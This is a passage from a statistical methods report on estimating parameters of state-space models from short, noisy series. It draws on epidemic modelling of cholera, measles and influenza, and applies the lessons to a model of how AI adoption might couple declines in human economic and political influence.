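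The cause appears to have been a few odd observations. In one of the two experiments, at the parameter values that synthetic likelihood preferred, the particle filter's effective sample size fell almost to zero at three points. PMMH avoided these collapses by choosing much more process noise, with a variance in reproduction of 2.35 compared with 0.21. When Fasiolo and colleagues used a measurement error with heavier tails, PMMH also attributed the cycles to biology. (The blowfly model has no measurement error of its own, so they had to add some before they could run a particle filter.)

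The disempowerment model could go wrong in the same way. If a political index jumps in one year, the estimated process noise may be high to account for the jump, which would hide a moderate coupling in the other years. Refitting the model with heavy-tailed errors would be a sensible check.

Using only selected features also loses information. For three cholera models, the posterior variances under synthetic likelihood were typically 7.2, 2.6 and 2.2 times those under PMMH. Fasiolo and colleagues recommend feature-based methods for exploring models and finding starting values, and a particle method for the final estimates. Twenty annual readings per domain contain little information, so the case for using the full likelihood in the final fit is even stronger.

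### Posterior or profile for a short series

PMMH failed to converge for a cholera model on which IF2 worked well, but it may require less computation than IF2 to measure uncertainty for a short annual series. A chain of 100,000 iterations with 1,000 particles simulates 2 billion years of the disempowerment model, while profiling all six couplings with IF2, as described earlier, simulates 24 billion years. A slow-moving chain would need more iterations, so several chains from different starting points should agree before anyone trusts the result.

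The posterior also doesn't depend on large-sample theory, because Bayes' rule applies to any amount of data. The profile method's cutoff of 1.92 log-likelihood units is an approximation that becomes accurate as data accumulate, and twenty years of data may be too little for a model with 18 unknowns. The spread of the posterior measures statistical uncertainty, unlike the spread of an IF2 swarm, and the analyst can carry that uncertainty into forecasts by simulating the future from each sampled parameter set.

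In exchange, the analyst has to supply a prior, and with little data the prior can determine the answer. If the likelihood is the same at every value of a parameter, and the prior treats that parameter as independent of the others, its posterior is identical to its prior. The flat profile in the previous section comes close to this case. The distribution PMMH would return for that coupling might have a clear peak, but the peak would come almost entirely from the prior.

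Partial information is harder to notice. If the data determine only the combined effect of AI adoption and a coupling, the posterior for the combination will be narrow, but the split between the two will depend on the prior. Both posteriors may then differ from their priors, even though the data cannot separate the two effects.

A very wide prior is risky. In the profile that was flat on one side, the likelihood stopped falling at high couplings. If it never fell again, multiplying it by a flat prior with no upper limit would give a function with an infinite integral, so no posterior would exist. The chain would drift towards ever larger couplings, but a finite run might still produce a plausible-looking histogram.

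Plotting each prior against its posterior reveals the simplest cases in which the posterior depends mostly on the prior, and refitting with a different prior reveals more. The likelihood profile is also useful because it involves no prior. If the profile for a coupling is flat, the data contain little information about that coupling, however narrow its posterior is.

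## What epidemic models have achieved with these methods

Epidemiologists have used particle filters and methods built on them to study cholera, measles and influenza, usually with hundreds of measurements from each place. State-space models suit epidemics because most infections go unseen, chance affects who infects whom, and health services record only some cases. The most successful studies combine long records with extensive outside knowledge of the disease. Even so, four expert teams who modelled cholera in Haiti agreed on a forecast that turned out to be wrong. A re-analysis of three of their models found that all three fitted the data worse than a simple statistical rule.

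### A hidden epidemic and its case reports

The simplest epidemic model divides a population of N people into S who are susceptible, I who are infected and R who have recovered. With a transmission rate β and a recovery rate γ, about βSI/N people catch the disease and about γI recover per unit of time. A simulation moves forward in short steps, such as a day, and draws the numbers of new infections and recoveries at random around these averages. The three counts are the hidden state. The measurement is the number of cases reported each week, which on average equals the week's new infections multiplied by a reporting rate.

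Unreported infections still affect the reported case counts, because the people who had them are no longer susceptible. In a hypothetical town of 10,000 people, everyone is susceptible at first and an infection lasts a week on average. Reported cases initially grow by 65% a week, a rate of 0.5 on the log scale. This rate equals the transmission rate β minus the recovery rate γ. Since γ is 1 per week, β is 1.5. Standard theory then implies that about 58% of the town, or 5,800 people, will be infected before the epidemic ends. If the health service reports 1,170 cases in all, it has recorded about 20% of infections.

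This calculation needs both the population and how long an infection lasts. If the infection really lasts two weeks, the same early growth implies that 80% of the town will catch it, and the reporting rate is only 15%.

In a city that expects 10,000 infections in a week, independent luck among individuals would typically change the total by only about 100, while school holidays or the weather could change it far more. In *Time Series Analysis via Mechanistic Models*, Bretó, He and colleagues (2009) allowed for this additional process noise by multiplying the rates by a randomly varying factor that is never negative and averages 1. The resulting models are easy to simulate but have no convenient transition density, so the researchers used iterated filtering to fit them to measles data and to a cholera record with two competing strains.

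### Cholera in Bengal and measles in English and Welsh towns

In *Inapparent infections and cholera dynamics* (2008), King, Ionides, Pascual and Bouma applied iterated filtering to 50 years of monthly cholera deaths in 26 districts of Bengal, or about 600 counts per district. They wanted to know how many infections are too mild to be recorded. Earlier estimates ranged from 3 to 100 such infections for each one with symptoms. They concluded that the ratio was far higher than researchers had supposed, and that immunity from mild infections fades quickly. Together, these findings could explain why an outbreak ends when few people have been seriously ill, and why another can soon follow.

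The importance of mild cases also depends on how infectious they are. According to *Cholera transmission dynamic models for public health practitioners*, a severely ill patient may shed bacteria for one to two weeks, while a person without symptoms typically sheds them for one day. Death counts contain no direct information about either group's infectiousness, so the Bengal finding depends on the structure of the model. It also depends on how well the search maximized the likelihood, and the 2008 log-likelihood for the Dhaka district was well below the best value found since.

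In *Plug-and-play inference for disease dynamics*, He, Ionides and King (2009) studied weekly measles reports from 20 towns in England and Wales between 1950 and 1963, before vaccination, with more than 700 counts per town. Their framework could handle both big cities, where measles persists, and small towns, where it dies out until someone brings it back. The study also supports a warning, which Wheeler and colleagues repeat, that a model's parameters may not match what doctors know about individual patients even when the model fits case counts well.

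Annual data are much rarer in this field. *Characteristics of measles epidemics in China (1951-2004) and implications for elimination* describes a model of three locations fitted to yearly incidence, with at most 54 figures per location. A modified particle filter estimated the population's hidden susceptibility, along with reporting rates and mixing patterns. The model took birth rates, death rates by age, migration, and vaccine coverage and efficacy as inputs, which made estimation much easier because the filter did not have to infer them from the incidence data.

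Forecasting is a stronger test of a model than fitting past data. *Modeling the influences of climate conditions on measles transmission in China* reports a study that used iterated filtering on data from 2005 to 2007 and then predicted 2008. In one example, the 95% prediction intervals contained all the 2008 observations when transmission followed a simple yearly wave, 75% when it depended on humidity, and 67% when it depended on humidity and temperature. The forecasts from the two climate models were overconfident, but the yearly wave did not necessarily give the best forecast, because wide intervals contain more observations.

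### A transmission rate that changes over time

Holidays, new strains and public caution all alter how fast a disease spreads. Drennan, Covington and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating dynamic transmission rates with a Black-Karasinski process in stochastic SIHR models*, treated the transmission rate as part of the hidden state. Its logarithm moves at random but tends to return to a long-run average:

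d ln βₜ = λ(μ − ln βₜ) dt + σ√(2λ) dBₜ.

Here μ is the long-run average, σ is the typical size of departures from it, λ is the speed of return to it, and dBₜ is a small normal shock. The rest of the model adds a group of hospital patients to the three basic groups.

Drennan and colleagues first tested particle MCMC on 250 simulated days of hospital counts. They fixed the average length of infection and the share of infected people who go to hospital, then ran a chain of 100,000 iterations. The chain recovered μ, σ and the path of the transmission rate well, but not λ. When the simulated epidemic had few cases, the likelihood barely changed with the parameters, and other estimates were also inaccurate. They therefore restricted the analysis to periods with more than five cases.

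The particle filter could often follow the transmission rate even when λ was wrong, especially if the true return was slow. The runs on real data used a fixed λ that corresponds to a memory of about 35 days. That value gave the best average accuracy in simulations, but it was not based on any measurement of influenza.

The real data were daily influenza hospitalisations in Arizona over two winters, with about 136 counts in each. The main estimated parameters were μ, σ and the rates at which people left the infected group and the hospital. The estimated hospital stay was 3 to 5.5 days, which overlaps the 3.4 to 11.5 days found in surveys. The transmission rate was more volatile in the second winter. Drennan and colleagues suggest that a mixture of influenza strains was responsible, but the model did not include strains and so could not test this. They also warn that the model may exaggerate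 transmission late in the season. It has no process noise in the movements between groups, so every unexplained change appears as a change in the transmission rate.

### Four teams and one forecast for Haiti

Cholera reached Haiti in October 2010, and early forecasts of its course were poor. *Spatio-Temporal Dynamics of Cholera during the First Year of the Epidemic* cites a model that put the main peak in several departments (administrative regions) in April 2011, although it had come in December 2010. The paper attributes the error partly to the use of department totals, which obscure local outbreaks.

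A later project had far more data. Lee, Chao and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving coordinated national immunity and cholera elimination in Haiti through vaccination*, asked four teams to estimate what vaccination campaigns could achieve. The teams had weekly case reports from all ten departments from October 2010 to January 2019, or roughly 4,300 counts. They shared population figures, vaccination history and vaccine efficacy, but otherwise made their own choices:

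- The national model treated Haiti as a single population, with random infections.
- The water model followed the ten departments, including travel and the flow of contaminated river water, but had no process noise.
- The rainfall model also followed the ten departments, with random infections and more contamination after rain.
- The agent-based model represented every resident individually.

There was good reason to think vaccination could work. *Mathematical Modeling of Endemic Cholera Transmission*, which describes the agent-based model, points out that Haiti has no obvious natural reservoir of cholera. A campaign would therefore have to reach only enough people to stop chains of infection from lasting through the year.

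The teams agreed that elimination would require an extensive nationwide campaign, and that many more people would otherwise fall ill. Haiti then had no confirmed cases from February 2019 to September 2022. When the study came out in July 2020, the country had already gone more than a year without one. Cholera returned in 2022, but this does not support the forecast of continued transmission in the years between.

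Four separate teams reached the same conclusion, but their agreement is weaker support than it seems because they drew on the same reports. They also all made forecasts by simulating forward from their model's starting conditions, not from the latest data, so a fault in that procedure could affect every model at once.

### Comparing a mechanism with a simple rule

Wheeler and colleagues refitted the national, water and rainfall models and compared each with a benchmark, a statistical model with no theory of cholera. The benchmark's expected count for each week is a + b × (the previous week's count), and the actual count varies around it with a negative binomial distribution, which allows more spread than a Poisson distribution. For the two models that divide the country into departments, they fitted a separate benchmark to each department and added the log-likelihoods.

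The table compares the models by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is twice the number of estimated parameters minus twice the log-likelihood. Lower values are better, so an extra parameter improves the AIC only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than one.

| Model | Original AIC | Refitted AIC | Benchmark AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| National | 6,101.8 | 5,486.3 | 5,585.3 |
| Water | 58,746.9 | 43,926.5 | 36,961.0 |
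| Rainfall | 67,723.2 | 34,733.9 | 35,945.2 |

All three original models did worse than the benchmark. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the original rainfall model, because its team fitted it only to data from March 2014 onward and excluded some of those data. But even on that smaller set, the refitted version had a log-likelihood about 2,500 units higher than the original. The comparison favors the original national model, because its figure uses the best of the many parameter sets from which its team made forecasts.

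Simulations from the original models looked similar to the data, so plotting them did not reveal the problem. Wheeler and colleagues found 32 papers that used dynamic models to draw conclusions about cholera in Haiti, and none compared its models with a non-mechanistic benchmark.

A mechanistic model can be useful without beating every benchmark, because we can use it to study questions that the benchmark cannot answer, such as what a vaccine would do. But if last week's count alone predicts this week's much better than the model does, the model is missing something important. Beating the benchmark is also only limited evidence that the model is right, because a model can fit well for the wrong reasons.

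The rainfall model's total across departments was better than the benchmark's, but the benchmark did better in Artibonite and Nord and was only slightly behind in Ouest and Centre. Those four departments had more than 77% of all reported cases. The rainfall model gained most of its advantage elsewhere, apparently by predicting new outbreaks after a week with no cases. It could use infections in other departments to do this, while each benchmark used only its own department's count. A benchmark that included the other departments would have been a harder test of the mechanism.

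### What the re-analysis changed

The national model improved mainly because Wheeler and colleagues used more computation to search for parameters. Its log-likelihood for some 430 weeks of data rose by about 303 units, which roughly doubles the probability it assigns to a typical week's count. The original team also weighted all its parameter sets equally in its forecasts, although some may have had log-likelihoods several hundred units below others.

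Wheeler and colleagues also modeled transmission with process noise and a steady trend. They estimated that transmission fell by 7.3% over the outbreak, with a 95% interval of 1.8% to 17.9%. Response teams had distributed soap and chlorinated water in affected areas, which could explain the fall, but so could any other factor that changed steadily over the same years. A fall in reporting would look similar, though other evidence suggests that reporting held steady or improved. The estimated seasonal pattern of transmission resembled the pattern of rainfall, which supports the model because it had no rainfall data.

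The water model remained poor. Because it had no process noise, only measurement error or its parameters could account for departures from its predicted path. Its original team had fitted the raw counts by least squares, which gives the largest outbreaks most of the influence, so Wheeler and colleagues used the logarithms of the counts. The refitted model gave an average length of immunity of 140 billion years and practically no transmission from person to person. Wheeler and colleagues suggest that permanent immunity let the model reproduce a long decline that actually had other causes, such as local vaccination and better hygiene, and they do not treat these estimates as discoveries about cholera.

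When the original team fitted the rainfall model, no available algorithm could readily fit all ten linked departments together. The team therefore fitted each department separately, using reported cases to represent infections in the others. It then used the estimated parameters in the fully linked model to make forecasts, although values that suit one version may not suit the other. Wheeler and colleagues fitted the linked model directly with an iterated block particle filter.

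Wheeler and colleagues also checked how well the model predicted each week's count and found that it failed sharply in October 2016, when Hurricane Matthew struck. Adding four parameters for the hurricane's effect in the two worst-hit departments raised the log-likelihood by 216 units. They also changed how the model handled the reporting rate. The original fit allowed this rate to fall from 97% to 9.7% in January 2018 because of a supposed change in the definition of a case, but they found no evidence to justify such a drop. The original fit had therefore attributed a fall in reported cases to lower reporting rather than to fewer infections, which would leave many more hidden infections at the start of a forecast.

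### Why the forecast failed

The original teams began every forecast from their model's starting conditions, which were years old by the end of the data. The rainfall model's, for example, dated from February 2014. A simulated epidemic could therefore be large in January 2019 even though few cases were actually being reported by then. Wheeler and colleagues instead started their national and rainfall forecasts from plausible states at the end of the data, as estimated by the particle filter. They report that the refitted models gave a moderate probability that cholera would disappear.

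Results in the original study's supplement support this explanation. In the simulations that had no cases in 2019 and 2020, cholera stayed absent until 2022. The original models could produce the right outcome, but most of their simulations started the forecast period from the wrong state.

Other researchers had already published different explanations, one citing unrealistic models and another citing unrealistic criteria for elimination. The simulations counted cholera as eliminated only after 52 consecutive weeks without any infections, so a country with a few undetected infections would fail that test even if it reported no confirmed cases.

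More than one of these explanations may be right. Poor fitting can make a reasonable model look unrealistic, and a model that omits improvements in hygiene may predict continued transmission however carefully someone fits it. Wheeler and colleagues also acknowledge that they already knew the outcome when they chose their changes. Their forecasts used a single best set of parameters for each model, which left out parameter uncertainty. One outcome in one country cannot show whether a "moderate probability" was accurate.

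The better-fitting models did not always forecast better. In the original study, the water model's forecast was closer to the actual disappearance than those of the models with process noise, yet the water model remained far behind its benchmark even after refitting. The re-analysis strongly supports better fitting and starting forecasts from current conditions, but it does not show that either would have produced the right policy advice in 2019.

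### What made these fits possible

Epidemic modellers had several advantages that came from the disease and its records, and not from the algorithms:

- They had hundreds of observations. The Bengal study had about 600 monthly counts per district, and the Haiti study had about 430 weekly counts per department.
- They saw repeated outbreaks. Each rise and fall is another chance to test the same parameters, and a value that fits one outbreak by luck will often fail on the next.
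- They had reasonable figures for the population. Everyone is in exactly one group, so more infections mean fewer susceptible people. Human influence over society has no known total of this kind.
- They could take durations from clinical work. Doctors can observe how long patients are ill, which separates the speed of transmission from the speed of recovery.
- They agreed on the basic mechanism. Infected people or contaminated water pass cholera to susceptible people. Researchers argue about the details, but not about whether more infection leads to more transmission. For the coupling from the economy to politics, even the sign is in dispute.

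Even with thousands of case counts, the Haiti models depended heavily on parameter values chosen in advance. Wheeler and colleagues list the main parameters of each model and mark those they kept at the original teams' values instead of estimating.

| Model | Estimated | Fixed in advance | Examples of fixed values |
|---|---|---|---|
| National | 15 | 7 | length of infection and of immunity, birth and death rates |
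| Water | 6 | 11 | length of infection, survival of bacteria in water, reporting rate |
| Rainfall | 34 | 6 | length of infection and of immunity, share of infections with symptoms |

These counts include the national model's formula for vaccine protection as one value and exclude other inputs such as population sizes, rainfall and rates of travel between departments.

Some of the fixed values were uncertain and differed between models. The average infection lasted two days in the national model, seven in the water model and five in the rainfall model. An infected person without symptoms was 5% as infectious as one with symptoms in the national model, 0.1% as infectious in the water model, and equally infectious in the rainfall model.

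The models also differed in how much of the epidemic went unrecorded. At least among unvaccinated people, the share of infections recorded is the share that cause symptoms multiplied by the reporting rate. This is about 68% in the national model, 4% in the water model and 25% in the rainfall model, so each reported case represents about 1.5, 25 or 4 infections, respectively. The models therefore imply very different numbers of people who have already been infected with cholera and may be immune.

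## What a short, noisy series can reveal about coupling strengths

Case counts often determine only a combination of parameters, such as the number of infections multiplied by the reporting rate. This is one reason the cholera modellers took so many values from outside the data. The coupling from the economy to politics can be just as hard to determine. The model's structure may make it impossible, or the series may be too short, noisy or smooth.

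A parameter is identifiable if unlimited data from the model would determine it. *Think before you fit* (2025) defines this formally as the requirement that different parameter values lead to different probability distributions for the data. A parameter is estimable if the data at hand determine it well enough to be useful. If a coupling is identifiable but not yet estimable, more data will eventually help. If it isn't identifiable, the analyst has to change the model, measure something else or bring in outside knowledge.

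### Parameters that appear only as a product

In the simplest failure of identifiability, two parameters appear only as a product, as in y = αβx, an example from the guide by Auger-Méthé and colleagues. Setting α = 2 and β = 3 fits any data exactly as well as α = 1 and β = 6. Barraquand and Gibaud (2025), in *Identifiability of linear stochastic state-space models with application to ecology*, describe a real case in which surveyors count only adult lapwings. The number of new birds in the model depends on the number of young per adult multiplied by the share of young that survive their first year. Two young per adult with 30% survival give 0.6 survivors, and so do 1.2 young with 50% survival. An analyst can estimate this product from adult counts, but cannot estimate the two rates separately, however many counts there are.

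A coupling can have the same problem if nobody knows the scale of an index. Suppose the economy affects politics with coupling c, and an economic index moves by k times the true change in human influence. In a linear version of the disempowerment model, politics then responds to the index with strength c/k, so a coupling of 2 with k = 1 looks the same as a coupling of 1 with k = 0.5. The ratio is enough to forecast politics from the index, but not to show whether the economy or culture has the stronger effect on politics, because the cultural index also has an unknown scale. The running example avoids this problem only by assuming that each reading equals the log-odds of influence plus an error.

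Data that cover a narrow range sometimes determine only the product of two parameters. The theta-Ricker model of population growth sets the growth rate at r[1 − (N/K)^θ], where N is the population and K is the level at which growth stops. When N is close to K, this is approximately −rθ(N − K)/K, so counts near K determine rθ but hardly constrain r or θ separately. Counts far from K would separate them, so both parameters are identifiable, but a series from a stable population may not contain enough information to estimate each one. Polansky, De Valpine and colleagues, in *Likelihood ridges and multimodality in population growth rate models*, show that this model can produce ridges and multiple peaks in the likelihood even when the equations are correct and there is no observation error.

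### What unlimited data would determine

Many arguments about identifiability concern a two-equation model, the simplest version of the linear one that the Kalman filter handles:

xₜ = ρxₜ₋₁ + process noise with variance σ²,

yₜ = xₜ + observation noise with variance τ².

The parameter ρ, between −1 and 1, says how much of this year's departure from normal persists into next year. The three parameters turn out to be identifiable, and the proof is short. Let V = σ²/(1 − ρ²), which is the long-run variance of the hidden state. An analyst with unlimited data would know three quantities exactly:

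- the variance of the readings, V + τ²;
- the covariance of readings one year apart, ρV;
- the covariance of readings two years apart, ρ²V.

Dividing the two-year covariance by the one-year covariance gives ρ. Dividing the one-year covariance by ρ gives V, and therefore σ². Subtracting V from the variance of the readings leaves τ².

The argument fails if ρ is zero, because both covariances are then zero and a process shock that lasts only a year looks exactly like a measurement error. In an animal population with strong density dependence, crowding quickly returns the population to its usual size, so ρ is close to zero. Knape (2008), in *Estimability of density dependence in models of time series data*, found in simulations that stronger density dependence was harder to estimate when the counts contained errors. The identifiability problem disappeared when the analyst knew the correct variance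 of those errors.

Barraquand and Gibaud extended this kind of check to linear models with several hidden variables. They use the spectral density, which describes how much a series varies at each frequency and contains the same information as its covariances. Most of the standard ecological models they tested passed. They conclude that the trouble ecologists have had with such models probably comes from series that are too short or vary too little. But two of the models that failed have close counterparts in the disempowerment problem:

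- Process noise and observation noise may be correlated. Bad weather can reduce a bird population and also make the surviving birds harder to see. Similarly, a political crackdown could reduce people's influence and also drive out the observers who would have recorded the loss. Even the two-equation model above is not identifiable if such a correlation exists and the analyst has to estimate it.
- A survey may miss one of the interacting parts. If two species affect each other and surveyors count only one, the data cannot determine the separate strengths of the two effects. Counting both species makes the model identifiable. A disempowerment model with no cultural index would have the same difficulty with the couplings to and from culture.

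A longer record may not compensate for a missing variable. Shamekh and Acquaviva (2026), in *Linking Dynamical Time Scales and Experimental Design to Parameter Identifiability*, trained neural networks to estimate the parameters of a simulated system in which slow variables interact with fast ones. The networks estimated the parameters of the fast process poorly from the slow variables alone, even with records 50 times as long as the shortest. Adding averages of the fast variables improved the estimates even in the shortest records. The main experiments had no measurement error, so real data would probably be less informative.

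Barraquand and Gibaud's results are only a guide to the disempowerment model, because their method assumes a linear system that has settled into a steady pattern and has no external input. In the disempowerment model, rising AI adoption keeps pushing the system away from where it started.

### A hundred observations, three parameters

An identifiable model can still be very hard to fit. In *State-space models' dirty little secrets* (2015), Auger-Méthé, Field and colleagues tested the two-equation model above under favourable conditions. They generated the data from the model itself, gave the fitting program the true starting state, and used 100 observations per series. They set ρ to 0.7 and the standard deviation of the observation noise to 0.1, and simulated 200 series at each of seven levels of process noise from 0.01 to 1.

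For every series they estimated the hidden states twice, once with the true parameter values and once with estimated ones. In 29.6% of the 1,400 simulations, using estimated parameters made the typical error in the states at least 50% larger. The problems were worst when observation noise was much larger than process noise. In those cases, many estimates of ρ and of the observation noise were close to zero. A fitted model with almost no observation noise treats each reading as nearly exact, which defeats the purpose of using a state-space model.

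Process noise and measurement noise are distinguishable only because process shocks persist and measurement errors don't, so the evidence for telling them apart is the correlation between successive readings.

| Process noise (standard deviation) | Share of the readings' variance due to the hidden state | Correlation between successive readings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2% | 0.01 |
| 0.02 | 7% | 0.05 |
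| 0.05 | 33% | 0.23 |
| 0.1 | 66% | 0.46 |
| 1 | 99% | 0.70 |

With 100 readings, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.1. The correlations in the first two rows are therefore too small to detect, and the estimate of ρ depends on the ratio of two such numbers. With 500 readings, the standard error is still about 0.045. Auger-Méthé and colleagues found that series of that length reduced but did not eliminate the problems, especially when observation noise was at least five times as large as process noise. With 20 readings, the standard error is about 0.22, so even the correlation in the third row would be hard to distinguish from zero.

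Fixing the observation noise at its true value reduced the share of problem cases from 29.6% to 5.0%. It helped least when that noise was large compared with the process noise, and in those cases some confidence intervals still covered the entire range of possible values. Analysts working with real data rarely know the exact size of the observation noise, and Knape warns them to account for the uncertainty in any estimate of it.

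Bayesian fits with vague priors often gave biased estimates with little sign of a problem. Most posteriors had a single smooth peak, and only 37 of the 1,400 fits failed to converge. Problem cases were easier to detect from their likelihood profiles, which had flat stretches or several peaks.

Auger-Méthé and colleagues had come across the problem while studying polar bears on drifting sea ice. They wanted to separate each bear's voluntary movement from the drift, as a measure of the energy it used. For three of the 15 bears, the model estimated almost no error in the drift data in at least one direction, although these bears had used the same ice as the others. These three also had some of the highest estimates of voluntary movement, so a researcher who trusted the fit might have concluded that they were unusually energetic.

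The disempowerment model fixes ρ at 1 for each domain, which is an advantage. Doing this in the simulations improved the estimates, although some still went wrong when observation noise was ten times as large as process noise. But the disempowerment model has to estimate couplings and direct effects, which the two-equation model doesn't contain.

### The best case for a single coupling

To see what an annual series could achieve at best, suppose that human influence over the economy falls by one percentage point a year and that the analyst knows it exactly. Political readings contain no error either, and nothing else affects politics apart from process noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The model for politics then reduces to

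change in political log-odds = c × x(t) + noise, with x(t) = −0.01t,

where c is the coupling from the economy to politics and x(t) is the economic loss after t years. Estimating c means fitting a straight line through the origin, and its standard error is 0.1 / √Σx(t)².

| Yearly changes observed | Standard error of the coupling | 95% interval if the estimate is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.51 | 1.0 to 3.0 |
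| 20 | 0.19 | 1.6 to 2.4 |
| 40 | 0.07 | 1.9 to 2.1 |

Doubling the series from 10 to 20 years reduces the coupling's standard error by almost two-thirds, compared with the usual reduction of about 29%, because the economic loss keeps growing. With a coupling of 2, the loss lowers political log-odds by 0.02 in the first year, a fifth of a typical random shock, and by 0.4 in the twentieth, four times a typical shock. The second decade therefore supplies 87% of the information in a 20-year series.

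Those later years may come too late to be useful, because a coupling can be estimated well only after it has greatly reduced political influence. If political influence starts at 0.80 and the coupling is 2, it will have fallen to about 0.57 after ten yearly changes and to about 0.06 after 20. A coupling of 0.2 would leave political influence at about 0.72 after 20 changes, but the coupling estimate would have a standard error of 0.19, so the analyst would usually be unable to rule out a coupling of zero.

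Errors in the political readings matter less than one might expect, because politics falls so far over two decades that moderate errors hardly obscure the decline. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the analyst knows the size of both kinds of noise, an exact Kalman filter calculation gives a standard error of 0.75 for 10 changes and 0.23 for 20.

Errors in the economic readings can distort the estimate. An error of 0.3 in log-odds amounts to about six percentage points of economic influence. Running the same regression on those readings as if they were exact would underestimate the coupling by about a fifth over 20 years, because random errors in an explanatory variable flatten the fitted line. A state-space model can correct for this, but only with a reasonable estimate of the size of the errors.

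### Why a steady trend is a poor experiment

The best case assumed that AI adoption has no direct effect on politics. Now suppose that it may have one, and that adoption rises in a straight line from zero, by 0.05 a year. The expected change in political log-odds in year t is then

−(0.05b + 0.01c) × t,

where b is the direct effect of adoption. The data determine the sum in brackets and nothing else about b and c. Each of these descriptions gives exactly the same predictions:

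- Adoption has no direct effect, and the coupling from the economy is 2.
- Adoption has a direct effect of 0.4, and there is no coupling.
- Adoption has a direct effect of 0.8, and the coupling is −2, so people respond to economic losses by tightening their hold on government.

Protecting people's economic position would protect politics in the first case, do nothing for it in the second and weaken it in the third. Another century of the same two straight lines would not help us tell these cases apart, so the coupling is not identifiable with these inputs.

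If the lines are not quite straight, the coupling becomes identifiable, but the estimate may still be very imprecise. Suppose a regression on adoption, with no intercept, explains a share R² of the variation in economic influence around its starting level. Estimating the direct effect as well then multiplies the coupling's standard error by 1 / √(1 − R²). If R² is 98%, the standard error for a 20-year series rises about sevenfold, from 0.19 to 1.32, and an estimate of 2 would have an interval from about −0.6 to 4.6. At the same R², getting the standard error back down to 0.19 would take about 75 years of data.

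Series that move steadily in one direction easily reach a share of 98%. If economic influence falls in a straight line and adoption accelerates gently, reaching 35% of its final level at the halfway point, the share is almost exactly 98%. Even if adoption grows with the square of time, R² is still 94% and the standard error is 0.75.

Reversals and temporary shocks are much more informative. The next table compares four 20-year histories. All four have the same process noise in politics and exact measurements. Adoption rises in a straight line in every row except the second.

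| Path of economic influence | Standard error if the direct effect is known | Standard error if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Falls 1 point a year | 0.19 | no limit |
| Falls 1 point a year, and adoption explains 98% of the variation | 0.19 | 1.32 |
| Falls 2 points a year for ten years, then recovers at the same rate | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Is 10 points lower in years 6 to 10 only | 0.45 | 0.47 |

The temporary drop involves much less total movement than the steady fall, so it gives a less precise estimate when the direct effect is known. When the direct effect is unknown, the temporary drop gives a far better estimate, because adoption keeps rising while the economy recovers. If politics then stops deteriorating, the coupling explains the change better than adoption does. Barraquand and Gibaud likewise suggest that disturbances could help estimate a model's parameters.

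The most useful shock for estimating the coupling is one that affects politics only through the economy. A war may damage people's economic and political influence together for several years, and a model that leaves out the war will attribute some of the political damage to the coupling.

Ordinary random movement in the economy also helps if analysts can detect it. With process noise of 0.1 in log-odds, economic influence would typically wander about three percentage points from a straight line over 20 years. If analysts measured economic influence exactly, this movement would reduce the standard error to roughly 0.8, even if adoption rose in a straight line. Poor measurement does the most harm here, because reading errors of six points would hide most of the movement.

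Gradual disempowerment is likely to produce steady trends in several series at once, and this is the hardest kind of data to interpret. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that disempowerment could become effectively irreversible, informative recoveries would also become rarer as it advanced.

### Intervals from twenty observations

The intervals above rely on the normal distribution and assume that the size of the process noise is known. The usual large-sample (Wald) interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It treats the log-likelihood as a parabola around its peak, as *A robust and efficient algorithm to find profile likelihood confidence intervals* (2020) explains, while a profile interval follows the actual shape of the likelihood. Both take their cutoffs from large-sample theory, so both can be too narrow with few observations.

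Suppose that every domain is observed without error, and an analyst uses maximum likelihood to estimate three effects on politics (those of adoption, the economy and culture) and the size of the process noise. With 20 yearly changes, the 95% Wald interval for a coupling contains the true value about 91% of the time, and the 95% profile interval about 92%. With 10 changes, coverage falls to about 85% and 88%. The intervals are too narrow because fitting the three effects uses up some of the data, which leads maximum likelihood to underestimate the process noise.

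In this simple regression, a standard t-distribution correction restores the coverage to 95%. No equally simple correction exists for a model with hidden states, where the likelihood may also be lopsided and the best estimate of a noise variance may be zero. In the three problem cases that Auger-Méthé and colleagues profiled, many of the Wald intervals missed the true values.

In *State Space Modeling of the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck Process with Measurement Error*, Li, Kenney and Gu (2026) checked the two kinds of interval by simulation. Their model, designed for gut bacteria, is a continuous-time version of the two-equation model above, and its main parameter is how fast the system returns to normal. They calculated the likelihood exactly, so none of the error comes from particle filtering. The table shows how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true value.

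| Readings | Wald interval | Profile interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 97% | 93% |
| 500 | 82% | 96.5% |
| 1,000 | 86% | 95% |
| 5,000 | 95% | 94% |

The coverage of the profile intervals was consistently close to 95%, which is a good reason to prefer them. The coverage of the Wald intervals was erratic and was worse with 500 readings than with 100. High coverage alone does not show that an interval is useful, because a very wide interval will usually contain the true value. All of these series had more than 20 readings.

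Li and colleagues also found that the speed of return is easiest to estimate when between about 10% and 63% of a departure disappears from one reading to the next and the measurement error is smaller than the hidden variation. If the system returns more slowly, the return may not be visible in the data at all. If it returns faster, successive readings are almost independent and contain little information about how the system moves. More frequent readings would help with a fast system, but a slow one needs a longer record.

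With a short series, the reliability of confidence intervals can also differ between parameters of the same model. *A gentle tutorial on accelerated parameter and confidence interval estimation* (2022) tested intervals for hidden Markov models, which are state-space models whose hidden state can take only a few values. For a short sequence, Wald intervals had almost 100% coverage for some of the probabilities of moving between states and comparatively low coverage for others. Intervals from likelihood profiles and from repeated simulation did better. However, the test replaced simulated samples in which the estimation failed to converge, so its coverage figures describe only samples that the model could be fitted to.

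### Simulating and refitting before using real data

The most direct way to find out whether a series could determine the couplings is to simulate data with known couplings and try to recover them. An analyst who knows the planned length of the series and the likely size of the errors can do this before collecting any data.

The first version of the test should use a linear approximation to the disempowerment model, so that the Kalman filter can calculate the likelihood exactly. Near the starting point, the change in influence in each coupling term is approximately

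hⱼ(t) − hⱼ(0) ≈ hⱼ(0)[1 − hⱼ(0)] × [zⱼ(t) − zⱼ(0)].

When economic influence falls from 0.80 to 0.70, the approximate model gives a change of 0.086 instead of 0.10. The difference doesn't affect the test, because the same model generates and fits the data.

The test has five steps:

1. Choose true values for all 18 parameters. Include cases in which the coupling of interest is positive, zero and negative.
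2. Simulate about 1,000 data sets for each case, with the planned number of years and the actual or expected path of AI adoption. Draw new process noise and new observation noise every time.
3. Fit the model to each data set by maximising the Kalman likelihood from several starting points, and calculate a profile interval for each coupling.
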